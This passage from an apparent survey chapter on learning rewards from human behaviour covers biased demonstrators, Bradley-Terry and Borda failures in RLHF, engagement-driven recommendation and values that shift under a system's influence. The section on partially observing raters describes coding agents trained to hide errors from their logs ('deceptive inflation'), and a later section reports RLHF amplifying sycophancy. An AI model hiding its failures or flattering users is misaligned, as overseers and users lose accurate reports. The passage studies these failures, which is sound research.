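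Their method estimates such biases from behaviour, and they tested it on 1,000 simulated drivers. It detected a tendency to ignore traffic cones better than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that even a driver with that tendency usually pays attention to them. The method assumes that the reward is already known, so it can't yet separate what a driver wants from what she failed to notice. Other recent work, including *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), still takes the options as given.

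### Wrong beliefs about the controls

People can also misunderstand what their actions do. Suppose a player prefers going left to going right by a margin of 2, but has mixed up the left and right buttons. At $\beta = 1$, she presses the wrong button 88 percent of the time. A learner that assumes she knows the controls will infer that she prefers going right by the same margin.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tested this in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* on a grid of 49 squares, using simulated users whose four direction buttons were scrambled. A standard IRL method failed to learn the users' rewards. To fix this, they first observed each user on tasks with known goals and inferred what the user thought each button did. When given those beliefs, the same IRL method learned accurate rewards on a new task.

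The known goals are essential. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the researchers' own. This fits Mindermann and Armstrong's argument that observing behaviour alone is not enough to separate what people want from how they go wrong. One known goal may not be enough, because the learner could explain everything the user does by supposing that the user thinks every button leads straight to that goal.

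Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The players often crashed, and their actions made more sense if they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers wrote software that replaced each key press with the action whose real effect came closest to what the player seemed to expect. Players then landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

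This is good evidence that the software helped, but weaker evidence that it had found the players' real beliefs. The software also slowed the lander by 30 percent, which might make the game easier for anyone. The experiment didn't test whether the software could infer an unknown reward from real players. Hong and colleagues later tested this in their Lunar Lander experiment.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. This doesn't require modelling people's beliefs, and the behaviour can contain any kind of mistake. But the people in the training examples must make the same kinds of mistakes as the people whose rewards the model later predicts, so its predictions could still be wrong for a group with different misunderstandings.

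### People who may be teaching

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may act differently to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If both the grass and the pavement are allowed, a "literal" person, who is just going about her business, is equally likely to take either, while a "pedagogic" person, who is teaching the robot, takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Both keep to the pavement if the grass is forbidden.

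Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. Its probability that the grass is allowed falls to one third if it assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is teaching. When she is literal and the grass is allowed, a robot that expects teaching will become certain of a false rule half the time. If she is teaching and the robot assumes she is literal, it will be less sure than it could be, but will still consider the correct rule more likely.

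Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. When a person and a robot share the same payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst:

| Person | Robot assumes she is | Why it does at least as well as the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | The robot makes the best response to a teacher |
| Teaching | Literal | Teaching helps a robot that takes her literally |
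| Literal | Literal | The robot makes the best response to a literal person |
| Literal | Teaching | |

They then tested the ranking on demonstrations from 60 people recruited online. The participants crossed grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible rewards. Some participants earned money only for their own score, while others also earned money for the score of a learner who would see their demonstration. As predicted, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were not trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

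Differences between people explain part of the result. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about 10 percentage points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the full result, so the participants must also have departed from the teaching model in ways the researchers had not identified.

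A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people's actions much better but did not improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example of nine observations. One model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the other does, but gives the true rewards a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). Its advantage comes from predicting an action that only one of the rewards could produce, so the learner already knew what that action meant. The other model is better for interpreting an action that both rewards could produce. As Christiano argued, predictive accuracy is an unreliable guide for choosing a human model.

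A robot can still benefit from expecting a person to teach if the person does so. In the block-building task of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a robot that expects a person to choose her action with its response in mind can distinguish two goals that a literal robot cannot. But this result is theoretical and relies on the assumption that failed for many participants in the 2019 study.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

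Despite all of these failures, a person who makes some mistakes can be more informative than a perfectly rational one. A commuter who always takes her best road shows only which road is best. If she sometimes takes a worse one, and does so less often the worse it is, her mistakes also show how much better the best road is.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect with simulated drivers. Each driver had one of four possible preferences for speed and had to merge into a lane with slower cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their preference. Among those who planned only three or five steps ahead, the ones who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. The learner was given the number of steps each driver planned ahead.

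| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true preference | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 is perfect) | Score when acting on the inferred reward (1 is optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four possible preferences, 25 percent is no better than guessing. The second and third columns of results come from a different learning method. In those results, a much better estimate of the reward improved driving only modestly.

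Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 randomly generated decision problems. For seven of the eight, including short-sightedness and excessive optimism, at least one degree of the bias made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. Many other degrees, especially the most extreme, made it less informative.

The benefit depends on modelling the bias. When the learner instead assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with a $\beta$ of 10, it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better, and may rank the two in the wrong order.

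A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner with such a model did much better than the Boltzmann learner, even when it knew the type of bias but not its strength, or when it confused planning only a few steps ahead with discounting the future too heavily. The Boltzmann learner may also have done worse partly because it fixed $\beta$ at 10 instead of estimating it.

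These simulations gave each person a single bias, but real people have several at once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) requires less knowledge of how people go wrong. It assumes only a limit on how far each of several demonstrators falls short of the best behaviour, and keeps the rewards consistent with all the demonstrators. It also cites work showing that adding imperfect demonstrations can reduce the number of rewards that fit.

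Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them. The teaching experiment is a reason for caution, because its participants had a financial incentive to be informative, yet the robot that expected informative teaching did no better than the one that took them literally.

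## Failures when learning from pairwise comparisons

Someone comparing two chatbot answers can see both options and doesn't have to write either, so comparisons avoid some of the problems with demonstrations. But developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model to turn comparisons into a reward, and this model can rank two answers in the wrong order even with unlimited data.

### What Bradley-Terry assumes about raters

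The model assumes that all raters share one reward, that their errors follow a logistic curve and that the other available answers don't affect their choices. These assumptions force the odds to be consistent across pairs. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, A must beat C 88 percent of the time. The model therefore can't represent circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

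Pukdee and colleagues prove exactly when a set of comparisons fits. Let $P(y,y')$ be the share of records in which $y$ beat $y'$. Bradley-Terry fits if and only if each answer has a positive strength $h(y)$ such that, for every pair in the data,

$$\frac{P(y,y')}{P(y',y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}.$$

The reward is then $\log h(y)$. Data meet this condition if the winners and losers come from two separate pools and are paired at random. Suppose A, B and C make up 50, 30 and 20 percent of the winners and 20, 30 and 50 percent of the losers. A's strength is $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ and C's is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, so the odds that A beats C are $2.5/0.4 = 6.25$ to 1. Any preferences that fit the model could have come from a process like this. The model may not fit if someone writes each winner by editing the loser, because the winner then depends on the loser.

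Fitting the comparisons well doesn't show that a model's scores represent what people value. If a company takes the preferred answers from a strong language model and the rejected answers from a weak one, an answer's score measures how much more often the strong model produces it than the weak one does.

When the condition fails, training settles on the wrong reward that best fits the comparisons, and that reward depends on which pairs raters compared. The learned scores can still look stable. In Pukdee and colleagues' simulation of people who did not follow the model, the scores came as close to their best-fitting values as they did for people who followed it.

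### Raters who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, mood or instructions. The most important case is disagreement between raters.

Suppose a chatbot can reply with a joke, a short plain answer or a long plain answer. Sixty percent of raters like the joke best, then the short answer, then the long one. The other 40 percent like the short answer best, then the long one, then the joke. The joke is most raters' favourite and beats each alternative in 60 percent of comparisons. But if raters compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives the short answer the highest score, 0.31 above the joke.

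| Pair | True win rate of the first answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Joke against short | 60% | 42% |
| Joke against long | 60% | 78% |
| Short against long | 100% | 82% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the alternatives. The short answer averages 70 percent and the joke 60 percent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an option can lose under Borda count even if it beats every other option head to head.

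Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, the predicted and actual average win rates are equal for every answer $y$:

$$E_z\big[\sigma(\hat r(y)-\hat r(z))\big] = E_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $z$ is an answer drawn from the same pool. The left side rises with $\hat r(y)$, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. In the table, the predictions for the joke average 60 percent, as they should, although both are wrong.

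The short answer may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable compromises, which critics call bland. The long answer's influence is harder to defend, because the joke would have won if raters had never seen the long answer. If the company draws pairs at random from a pool of answers, the short answer overtakes the joke once long answers make up more than a fifth of the pool. A language model that produces many paraphrases of the long answer could therefore change the winner even if every rater's preferences stayed the same.

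Raters may also have a reason to lie. If everyone who likes the joke best claims to prefer the long answer to the short one, the short answer's average falls to 40 percent and the joke wins.

Disagreement among raters can also produce circular preferences, even if each rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

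### Strong preferences and average welfare

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. Suppose reading about the grants lowers utility by 1 for 80 percent of users and raises it by 20 for the other 20 percent. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 3.2 but loses 80 percent of comparisons, so it scores 1.39 lower than leaving them out.

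The scores rank answers by average value if the hidden influences on each answer are independent and have the same distribution, as everyday changes in mood might. The two rankings can differ when people disagree more about some answers than about others. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, no method that uses only their choices can be guaranteed to recover the ranking by average value, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater cares. It is sometimes useful that Bradley-Terry doesn't give strong feelings extra weight, since a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

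Noisy choices contain some information about how strong a preference is, because a rater who barely cares chooses almost at random. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this helps. They assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with her own values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied by a reliability $\beta$. They measure a method by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves.

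If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 at $\beta = 5$. For example, suppose 20 percent of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80 percent value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Every answer then wins about half of its comparisons against any other. A is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08, but unlimited data would not show which answer is A.

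The guarantee for Bradley-Terry is weaker. If training can choose any answer, its distortion is at most the square of this figure, or about 6.4. It can be much worse when developers limit how far training moves a language model from its original behaviour, as they usually do. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and there are two groups of users:

| Answer | Value to 95% of users | Value to 5% of users | Average value |
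|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

Users choose A over B 69 percent of the time. Against C, B wins 5.6 percent of the time and A only 4.2 percent, because the few users who love B choose it so reliably. If 98 percent of the answers in the comparison pool are C, Bradley-Terry scores B above A. This matters when the model cannot learn to produce C because it almost never did so originally and training has to keep it close to its original behaviour. The choice is then between A and B, and training favours B.

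Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this the distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Their construction relies on raters comparing answers that are very different from the ones the original model produces. They leave open how large the distortion can get when the raters compare answers from the original model.

The same concern applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley-Terry to users' votes. The top model could be worth less to the average user than one ranked below it.

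### Mixed instructions and self-written prompts

Hidden context also affects real reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training comparisons | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
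|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A harmful answer often looks more helpful than a refusal, and the combined model had no information about which standard a rater had applied. The researchers then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Judging answers by the low end of this range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4 percent, with 66.2 percent agreement on helpfulness. This method works when a cautious developer would want answers to satisfy all the conflicting standards. It would not help the student who needs a Pell Grant, because an answer that divides users would receive a low score.

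*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a different problem that arises when raters write their own prompts. Medical experts tend to ask about obscure conditions and to prefer technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favor technical answers to questions about obscure conditions, even when a frightened patient is asking. Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between who writes a prompt and who judges the answers, although experts and patients would still disagree.

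### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some raters can't see what they need to judge, however carefully they look. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who observe only part of a system's behaviour and choose based on what they believe happened.

Suppose a program is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and the rater sees only the coding agent's log. One agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, and its log contains an error whenever it fails. Another succeeds 70 percent of the time and hides its errors. A rater who trusts a clean log will credit the second agent with 10 every time and the first with 8 on average, so training will favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

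The opposite problem is called overjustification, in which a system does worse work to make a better impression. Suppose the first agent could write either a brief log or a detailed one. The brief log is worth 8, but the rater values it at 5 because they assume it means failure half the time. The detailed log proves what happened but wastes time worth 1, so the rater values it at 7. Training therefore favours the detailed log.

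Lang and colleagues prove conditions under which training always produces one or both of these failures. A learner that knows what the rater could see can sometimes correct for it and recover the reward up to a constant, but in other realistic cases it can't. For example, if two outcomes always look the same to the rater, her choices don't show which she would prefer.

### Judging results or decisions

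Robotics researchers often ask people to compare short clips of behaviour. The usual model assumes that people add up the reward in each clip and prefer the larger total. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which measures how much worse the actions in the clip were than the best ones available:

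$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

$V^*$ is the value of a state if the person acts optimally from then on, and $Q^*$ is the value of taking a particular action in that state and acting optimally afterwards.

Suppose a commuter is ten minutes from home and each minute of driving has a reward of −1. Two clips each show two minutes of driving, towards home in the first and away from home in the second. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. But the second clip leaves her 12 minutes from home instead of 8. Its regret is 4 and the first clip's is zero, so at $\beta = 1$ the regret model predicts that 98 percent of people prefer the first clip.

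Knox and colleagues found in many tests on human preferences that the regret model described people's choices better than summed reward did. With limited simulated data, it also tended to produce better behaviour. They left its use with large neural networks to later work.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. The learner then gives each action a "reward" equal to minus its regret. This is the true reward plus a shaping term with $V^*$ as the potential, so it fails as the shaped reward did at the fork between the swimming pool and the café, and the learner would still turn left after the council diverted the left road.

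The distinction matters less when raters compare complete answers to one prompt. If both clips start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, the two models make identical predictions. The distinction could matter when raters compare single replies in a longer conversation. A clarifying question gives the user nothing immediately, but a rater may prefer it because it leads to a better answer later.

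### When the fitted reward reverses a preference

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that if raters' choices follow Bradley-Terry, the learned reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. They then construct a case in which the choices don't follow Bradley-Terry and the learned reward favours the opposite kind of answer to the one the average log-odds indicate. Answers *a* and *b* agree with the user's false belief, while *c* and *d* correct it.

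| Pair | How often raters prefer the agreeing answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| *a* against *c* | 41% | 40% |
| *a* against *d* | 13% | 50% |
| *b* against *c* | 36% | 47% |
| *b* against *d* | 98% | 58% |

The average log-odds are 0.32 in favour of agreeing, when weighted by how often the language model produces each answer. But the fitted reward is 0.07 lower on average for the agreeing answers, so a little training on it would make the chatbot less sycophantic. The error happens to help here, but if *a* and *b* were the corrections instead, with the same numbers, the fitted reward would favour agreement on average even though the log-odds favoured correction.

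This reversal is not clear-cut, because when choices don't fit one reward, their overall direction can depend on how an analyst averages them. The log-odds are positive only because of the 98 percent win rate. Averaging the win rates instead gives the agreeing answers 48 percent, so by that measure the raters already leaned slightly towards correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward will have the same direction as the log-odds if these are large enough compared with the model's prediction errors. In this example the errors average 17 percentage points, which is far too much for the guarantee to apply.

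They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's first reply. For roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the user. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so differences in style may account for part of the gap.

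The experiments don't separate errors in the Bradley-Terry model from raters' genuine preference for answers that agree with the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that this preference is stronger when raters judge answers to their own prompts, because the raters may share the misconception in the prompt.

### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend reward models trained this way. A reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, so its scores can be any increasing function of the true reward. Bradley-Terry can preserve that order, and so can an ordinary classifier trained to predict which answers win. They compared such methods in more than 12,000 experimental setups with six language models and two datasets.

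The Borda result supports this defence. Suppose all raters share one reward and pick the better answer more often when the difference in reward is larger, but their errors follow some curve other than the logistic. A better answer then has a higher average win rate. If the company draws both answers in each pair from the same pool and every answer can have its own score, Bradley-Terry ranks all the answers correctly.

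Bradley-Terry can rank answers in the wrong order when raters sometimes choose at random and don't compare every pair. Suppose raters choose at random 10 percent of the time and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry. Answer A has a true reward of 3, and raters compare it only with a reference answer worth 0. Answer B is worth 2.8, and raters compare it only with a third answer worth 1.4, which they also compare with the reference. The random choices shrink large estimated differences proportionally more than small ones, so Bradley-Terry puts A 2.28 above the reference and B 2.44 above it, ranking B over A.

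The defence also doesn't cover raters with different values or a limited view. In the joke example, the learned scores reverse the majority's preference, and in the coding agent example they reverse the true order.

Learning the correct order is enough for a developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It may not be enough for reinforcement learning, which maximises average reward, so the size of each difference matters. Suppose a chatbot can guess an answer or admit that it doesn't know. A right guess is worth 1, admitting ignorance 0 and a wrong guess −10. If guesses are right 80 percent of the time, guessing is worth −1.2 on average, so the chatbot should admit ignorance. Suppose the same raters, who choose at random 10 percent of the time, compare each pair equally often. Bradley-Terry then learns rewards of about 0.8, 0 and −2.6. The order is right,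 but guessing appears to be worth 0.12 on average, so training will teach the chatbot to guess.

Training can also magnify small errors. Under the standard formula, training multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their scores and $\beta$ is now the strength of training. With $\beta = 10$, the short answer's lead of 0.31 over the joke would turn even odds into about 21 to 1.

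### What a larger reward model changes

Modern reward models are large neural networks that read the whole prompt and answer, so nobody has to list the relevant features in advance, which removes a source of error. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. Once fitted, such a reward can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other, because the same weights apply to every comparison. Later work extended the result to some richer forms of reward. If each answer could have its own score, the fitted reward would always preserve a unanimous preference.

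But a large network usually keeps the Bradley-Terry link between rewards and choices. The Borda theorem already assumes unlimited data and lets the scores take any values, so a bigger network would still rank the short answer above the joke.

A network can infer some hidden context from clues about the rater in the prompt. For example, a question full of medical terms probably comes from an expert. These clues are most useful when raters write their own prompts, but in that case the network can also fail to separate what a question needs from what the people who usually ask it like. Having the company assign prompts at random fixes this problem but also removes the clues, so the network averages over raters again.

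## When the learner changes the behaviour it learns from

Most of the learners so far have observed people without affecting them, but a recommendation system can't. It learns from what people click, uses the result to decide what to show them next, and then learns from the clicks that follow. This changes people's options, their information and eventually their habits, so each update is an intervention of the kind that worried Lucas.

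Suppose a viewer used to watch one political video a day, and after a month with a new feed she watches ten. Her values may be the same, and the new feed may just offer more tempting videos. She may be watching videos she doesn't enjoy because she thinks this will improve her recommendations. Or using the feed may have changed what she wants.

Her viewing record looks the same in each case, but experiments could help distinguish them. If she goes back to one video a day when the platform restores the old feed, her values probably haven't changed. If she watches less after hearing that the system no longer tracks her viewing, she was trying to steer it. If she still watches ten a day under the old feed, she has either a new habit or a new taste, and we can't tell which from her behaviour.

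A structural model is most useful when only a person's choices have changed, because the preferences it estimates still apply. If she is steering the system, the model also has to include her beliefs about how the system works. If her values have changed, there is no longer a single reward to estimate.

### More engagement, less value

Platforms often treat engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, as revealed preference, assuming that people who watch more like what they see. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

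In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, with probability $p$, the impulsive self wants another and the user continues without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth $v$ on average to the reflective self until she has had enough, and after each one she still wants more with probability $q$. Staying for an item means giving up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

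She therefore wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and gains $v-W$ from each. Her impulsive self then keeps her for another $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs her $W$:

$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{value to her} = \frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

If a visit would have negative value, she stays away. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. With $v = 1.5$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, she always wants ten items.

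| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

As a platform makes its content more moreish, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where a visit is worth nothing to the user. In one example, moreish content produces visits that average 14 items and are worth 1 to her. Content with no moreishness that held her real interest for 14 items would produce visits of the same average length but worth 7, so the platform can't tell the two cases apart from average viewing time.

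The videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable, so moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose $v$ rises with moreishness, so that $v = 1.5 + p$. The value of a visit then peaks at $p = 0.68$, when she views about 12 items. Engagement peaks at $p = 0.93$, when she views about 24 items and gains nothing from the visit.

More generally, if the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less value per item. A long series of instructional videos fits the second case if one short video would have been enough. Maximising engagement is nearly harmless if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

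A platform could estimate $p$ by asking users how long they meant to stay. If they wanted ten items and viewed 14, the four extra items imply that $p = 0.8$. With an estimate of $v$, perhaps from satisfaction surveys, the platform could predict the effect of a change it had never tried. Suppose it replaces a tenth of the items with reminders to take a break, which are worth nothing, tempt nobody and don't satisfy the user's interest. The model predicts that the value of a visit will rise from 1 to 1.3. If the content had not been moreish, the same reminders would have lowered the value from 5 to 3.9.

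Structural models are designed to make this sort of counterfactual prediction. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same idea when it compares language models with people by the trade-offs their choices imply, on the grounds that these should carry over to new conditions. But Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption that viewing data cannot establish.

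### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement and stated preferences differ on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-predicting ranking algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

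The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| User's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |

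Twitter's internal experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. A learner relying on time spent would conclude that users clearly prefer the algorithm's choices. But when asked, users report only a slight preference for those choices overall, and they prefer the chronological selection for political tweets.

The answers may not reveal what users value either, since people sometimes say what they think they ought to want. To see what would happen if a platform relied on these answers, Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents, and attacks on those opponents remained about as common.

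The algorithm also influences the audit's baseline, the chronological timeline. Over time, the ranking affects which accounts people follow and what those accounts post, and both determine what appears in that timeline. The comparison may therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

A later audit suggests how misreading engagement could reinforce itself. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The values in posts from accounts people followed matched their own fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the correlation was −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts.

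People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies matched their values much less closely, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to argue. The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. A learner that treats an angry reply as a sign of interest will show the user more posts of the same kind, which produce more angry replies that seem to confirm the mistake. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop causally, and their data on individual engagement include only 961 actions by 149 people.

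### People who manage the algorithm

Developers sometimes train people to choose in the way a model assumes, but people also change their behaviour without being trained. For example, a viewer may skip videos she would enjoy so that similar ones don't fill her feed. Suppose she expects that watching one cat video will turn her next ten recommendations into cat videos. If a cat video is worth $c$ to her and other videos are worth 0.8 on average, she expects a total of $11c$ from watching it and 8 from skipping it, so she skips it whenever $c$ is below about 0.73. A learner that ignores her planning could therefore mistake a video worth 0.7 to her for one worth less than nothing.

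Her belief about the algorithm can affect her choices even if it is false. If she thought the platform tracked only likes, she would watch the video but not like it. Any change to the system may also change what she believes.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people behave this way. The researchers recruited 750 people to use a music player that chose songs at random, so any differences in behaviour had to come from what people believed. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second.

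To check whether participants were simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted, Cen and colleagues promised half of them personal recommendations at the end. This promise also changed their behaviour on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported steering real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. A five-minute session with an unfamiliar music player can't show how much such steering distorts the data of a platform that people have used for years, but randomly varying what people believe is a good way to separate their tastes from their strategy.

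Raters can be strategic too, as when people who liked the joke best lied about their second choice. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who each want the finished system to serve their own preferences. Under one existing method for combining raters' rewards, a single rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

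Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a method that always makes honesty a rater's best strategy can choose very poor answers. A designer might want such a method because it removes the need to model strategy. But a theorem from voting theory implies that it must either always obey one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. Suppose it obeys one of ten raters. Her favourite answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while another answer is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to everyone else. The method picks her favourite, which has an average value of 0.1, when the other answer averages nearly 1.

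One proposal is to take the median of the raters' estimated weights on each feature. If five raters' weights on brevity are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the last rater can raise the average from 3 to 6 by pretending hers is 20, but the median stays at 3. With enough data, raters gain almost nothing by lying, provided the system can adjust each feature independently. That condition often fails, since a chatbot can't make its answers much shorter without also leaving things out.

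### When values themselves change

The impulsive viewer and the strategic one both had fixed values that a good enough model might recover. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider people whose values change in response to the system. They extend the Markov decision process with a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action now affects both the next state of the world and the next $\theta$:

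$$p(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good by one and bad by another.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and he scores each further one at +100. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original views. If inaction scores zero, the best plan over ten steps depends on whether it is scored by Bob's original views or by his views as a believer.

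| Whose judgement counts | Best plan | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Show him conspiracies every time | −100 + 900 = 800 |
| Bob's at the end | Show him conspiracies every time | 1,000 |
| Bob's at the start, if he isn't a believer | Leave him alone | 0 |
| Bob's at the start, if he is already a believer | Show him conspiracies every time | 1,000 |

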